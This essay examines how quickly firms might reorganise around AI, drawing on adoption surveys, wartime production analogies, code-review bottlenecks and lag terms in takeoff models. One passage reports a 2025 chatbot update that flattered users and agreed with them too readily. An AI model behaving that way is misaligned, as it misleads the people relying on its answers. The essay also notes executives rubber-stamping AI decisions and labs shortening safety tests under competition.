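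Other counts are higher. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four rich countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) uses a much stricter measure, counting only companies that have AI carrying out tasks within their business processes.

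| What counts as adoption | Date | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Any use in the past two weeks, all US employers | September–October 2026 | 24.6% |
| The same, firms with at least 250 staff | Six surveys to October 2026 | 40.7% |
| Paying for an AI product | September 2026 | More than half |
| Active use, in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% |
| AI performing tasks in business processes, S&P 500 | 2025 | 5.7% |

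The last row is the most relevant to reorganisation, though it is also the oldest. Technology companies account for two-thirds of the most advanced adoption it records. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among American firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions. Sales and marketing is the most common function, while production, distribution and sourcing are among the least common. Most firms have so far added AI without changing much about how they work.

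The effects on productivity are correspondingly small. Nine in ten of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported that AI had no effect on productivity or employment at their own firm over the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week and expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper mostly completed in June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that the recent rise in American productivity growth probably has causes that predate generative AI.

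Some firms have gained more. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) credits AI investment with early productivity gains from building organisation capital, a form of intangible capital. *Fact of the Week* (Long, 2026) puts the difference at about one percentage point of growth a year between 2018 and 2024. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 750 executives, also found gains in output per worker, which the executives expected to strengthen during 2026. But the S&P 500 study found no significant link between AI adoption and revenue per employee.

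These results conflict less than they seem to. An executive would hardly notice a 1% gain among everything else that affects a firm in a year, and firms that invest heavily in AI are probably better run to begin with. AI agents have also improved a great deal since the winter of 2025–26, when many of these executives answered. The surveys are decent evidence that reorganisation had barely begun by then, but few of the firms were under much pressure, so we can't infer much about how fast firms could reorganise if they were.

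### Which wartime conditions would return

An AI race between states would put firms under some of the same pressures as the war did, but ordinary competition would create hardly any of them.

| Condition | In the war | Race between states | Competition between firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable product | Yes | For weapons, chips and computing power | Rarely |
| One dominant buyer | Yes | In defence | No |
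| Guaranteed demand | Largely | For chosen suppliers | No |
| Public finance of risk | Yes | For buildings and machines | No, though investors fund new firms |
| Power to stop rival uses | Yes | In an emergency | Only inside each firm |
| Idle resources | Millions of unemployed workers | Few people, perhaps many AI agents | The same |
| Public consent | Strong after Pearl Harbor | Depends on the threat | Weak |

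Wartime officials could count bombers and compare one plant with another. A government in an AI race could do the same with drones or chips. It would have no such number for a bank's lending or a hospital's care, where people disagree about what a good result is and may wait years to see it. Competing firms can measure profit, but profit responds slowly to new procedures and changes for many other reasons, so managers are tempted to count something easier, such as how many of their staff use AI.

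A government would be the main buyer of military AI and could promise suppliers years of orders. But defence is a small part of the American economy. To make insurers and retailers reorganise, a government would have to rely on taxes, subsidies and rules, none of which would guarantee an insurer more customers once it had reorganised.

Public money would also work less well than it did for factories. The Defense Plant Corporation owned factories it could sell if orders stopped, but no agency can own a bank's new procedures or sell them if the project fails. A government could reimburse its own contractors for reorganising, as cost-plus contracts did during the war. Faster tax write-offs like those of 1940 would add little, since firms can usually deduct wages and training in the year they pay for them. Governments may also not want the risk. When OpenAI's finance chief suggested a federal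 backstop for AI financing in November 2025, the White House's AI adviser replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI.

The ban on civilian cars protected each carmaker from losing customers to the others while it converted. Reorganising around AI takes the time of experienced managers and engineers more than it takes materials, and a firm that pulls them off their ordinary work will lose business to rivals that don't. A government could in principle order a whole industry to stop developing other products for a year, but it seems very unlikely to do so in an industry such as insurance, even during an AI race.

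Idle labour is the one wartime condition that AI could improve on. Extra copies of an AI agent can start work as soon as there are chips to run them, without anyone leaving another job. But the agents still need people to explain how a particular firm really works, and those people are scarce.

Public consent would be harder to get than in 1942, when war work brought overtime pay and ended unemployment. Half of American adults told the Pew Research Center in 2025 that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and a tenth were more excited than concerned. Dockworkers on the American east and Gulf coasts went on strike in 2024 and won a contract the next year that limits automation. A frightening advance by a rival state could change opinion quickly, as Pearl Harbor did, but a fall in a competitor's prices would not.

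### Reasons to expect faster change

Competition can reorganise an economy by removing firms that don't change. Carl Shulman, in his interview with 80,000 Hours, expects companies run entirely by AI to be so much faster and cheaper that they drive out those that wait for human decisions. The manufacturing evidence gives this some support, since younger plants, which have fewer old routines to lose, suffered less from adopting AI. New shipyards also grew quickly in the war, but they had a customer waiting for every ship, while a new bank needs a licence, capital and depositors who trust it. Replacement is likely to be quick in software and advertising, and slow in banking and health care.

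AI can also do part of the reorganising, which would ease the kind of management shortage that held back wartime aircraft firms. An AI system that has read all of a firm's documents could draft procedures, move records between systems and train staff. Shulman thinks management is one of the most attractive places to use AI because managers are expensive and their decisions matter a great deal. If the law required a person to decide, he expects that person would sign whatever the AI adviser proposed, as busy executives already do with their subordinates' memos. That would remove both the delay of waiting for a human decision and most of the protection the law was meant to give.

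The biggest difference from the war is that software can be copied instantly. Workers at a new bomber plant had to learn much of the work for themselves, but when an AI supplier fixes a fault, every customer can have the correction the same day. Baslandze and colleagues describe AI adoption as mostly renting intangible capital, so a firm can use much of what others have already paid to develop.

Suppose 50 insurers each handle 1,000 unusual claims with the same AI agent, and the error rate falls by 20% with every doubling of experience. If the supplier can use the lessons from all 50,000 claims, every insurer gets 5.6 more doublings than if each insurer's lessons stayed private, and an error rate about 72% lower. In practice, business contracts often bar suppliers from training on customers' data, and the insurers' rules and records differ. McElheran and colleagues did find large gains at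 plants that didn't use AI themselves but belonged to firms that used it elsewhere, evidently because knowledge moves well inside a company, where nobody has a reason to withhold it.

### What would still take time

Software firms should be among the quickest to reorganise, because their product is digital and their staff know the tools. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms with software engineers from January 2021 to March 2026, comparing those that adopted AI coding tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. AI agents led firms to write 30% more lines of code. The number of finished pieces of work rose slightly, but the rise could have been chance, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%.

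The extra code got stuck in review, where engineers check each other's work before it goes into use. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. Suppose a team has 400 hours a week, and each change takes three hours to write and one to review. The team finishes 100 changes a week. Agents that make writing 30% faster cut the writing time to 2.3 hours per change. If managers move people from writing to reviewing to keep the two in balance, the team finishes 121 changes a week. If each review also takes an hour and a half because the agents' code is harder to check, the team finishes 105.

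Better AI may remove this bottleneck by writing cleaner code and reviewing it. Similar bottlenecks will probably appear in other trades, though, and the law will often hold someone responsible for the work. A doctor is responsible for a diagnosis, and a bank for refusing a loan, no matter who or what drafted the decision. Even to buy the software, firms have to go through security checks, legal approval and small trials. These steps took some firms longer than others, which let Chen and Stratton compare early and late adopters.

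Competing firms also duplicate each other's work. In the war, governments paid firms to build each other's designs, but competing banks will each solve the same problems in secret, except where they buy a solution from a common supplier.

New AI models arrive several times a year, and each can undo some of what a firm has learned, much as switching to a new bomber undid part of a plant's progress. How much is lost depends on how similar the work remains, as it did when shipyards moved on from the Liberty ship. Clean records and a clear account of who decides what will remain useful whichever model a firm uses, while elaborate instructions written around one model's weaknesses will lose their value when that model is replaced. Frequent improvement also gives firms a sensible reason to wait, since next year's model may need less preparation. Pressure would weaken that reason, and some firms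 would pay for work they soon had to discard.

### The cost of haste

In the model behind the J-curve, the faster a firm invests, the more output it loses for each extra unit of investment. If the loss in each year rises with the square of the pace, a reorganisation that costs $5 million over three years would cost $15 million in one. Shareholders might accept the higher cost if they expected slower firms to fail, but many of the firms that paid it would fail anyway.

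Copying also makes errors do more harm. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were using, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because other tests and early users' reactions were good. It withdrew the update within days, whereas shipyards needed months to deal with cracked hulls. A software fault can be much quicker to reverse if somebody notices it, but a bank that had wrongly refused thousands of loans might not find out for years.

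OpenAI has already changed its plans under competitive pressure. In January 2025, after the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released a cheap and capable reasoning model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would bring some releases forward. In April the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to check new models, compared with months for GPT-4. That month OpenAI also revised its policy on dangerous capabilities so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change, and to make one only if it did not meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm.

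Three months later OpenAI postponed a model that anyone could download, saying it needed more safety tests. Altman pointed out that the company could not take the model back once it was out. The model came out about three weeks late, while Chinese laboratories were releasing strong downloadable models. In May 2025 Anthropic, a rival laboratory, had released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or similar weapons. In doing so, it kept its commitment to add the safeguards.

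Competition therefore shortened some checks but did not eliminate them, and the laboratories were most careful where a mistake would be permanent. These decisions changed release dates by days or weeks. If laboratories dropped their tests altogether, a hospital that needs two years to reorganise would gain almost nothing and would bear more of the risk.

### Lags in a takeoff model

A takeoff model without adjustment lags assumes that firms get the full benefit of each new AI system as soon as it exists. The error is largest when AI improves fastest. Suppose the output that firms could achieve with the best available AI grows at a steady rate g, and they adjust to each improvement with an average lag of T years, some sooner and some much later. Then

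actual output ÷ possible output = 1 ÷ (1 + gT)

| Average lag | Possible output doubles every 5 years | Possible output doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 64% | 27% |
| 2 years | 78% | 42% |
| 6 months | 94% | 74% |

In this simple case, the lag lowers the level of output but not its eventual growth rate. If the extra output also pays for chips and research that improve AI further, as in most takeoff models, the lag slows growth too.

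Some lags could shrink a lot. Getting access to a new AI model already takes so little time that a modeller could leave that step out. Drafting procedures, moving records and training people could go much faster if AI did most of the work and owners accepted a deeper dip. These steps are shortest in new firms and in AI laboratories, which need few outside approvals to change how they do research. A model of AI speeding up AI research can reasonably use a lag of months, though it should still include time for checking and running experiments.

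The model should keep other lags. Tests that depend on waiting, such as whether borrowers repay or patients recover, take about as long under pressure as without it. Legal duties and licences should stay unless the modeller also assumes that a government removes them, which is more likely in a race between states than in ordinary competition. Customers take time to move to new firms, and older firms can lose good routines while they change. Nobody has measured these lags well enough to give one figure for the whole economy. A reasonable starting estimate is roughly two to five years for large firms in open markets, longer for banks and hospitals, and shorter where a government treats reorganisation as an emergency.
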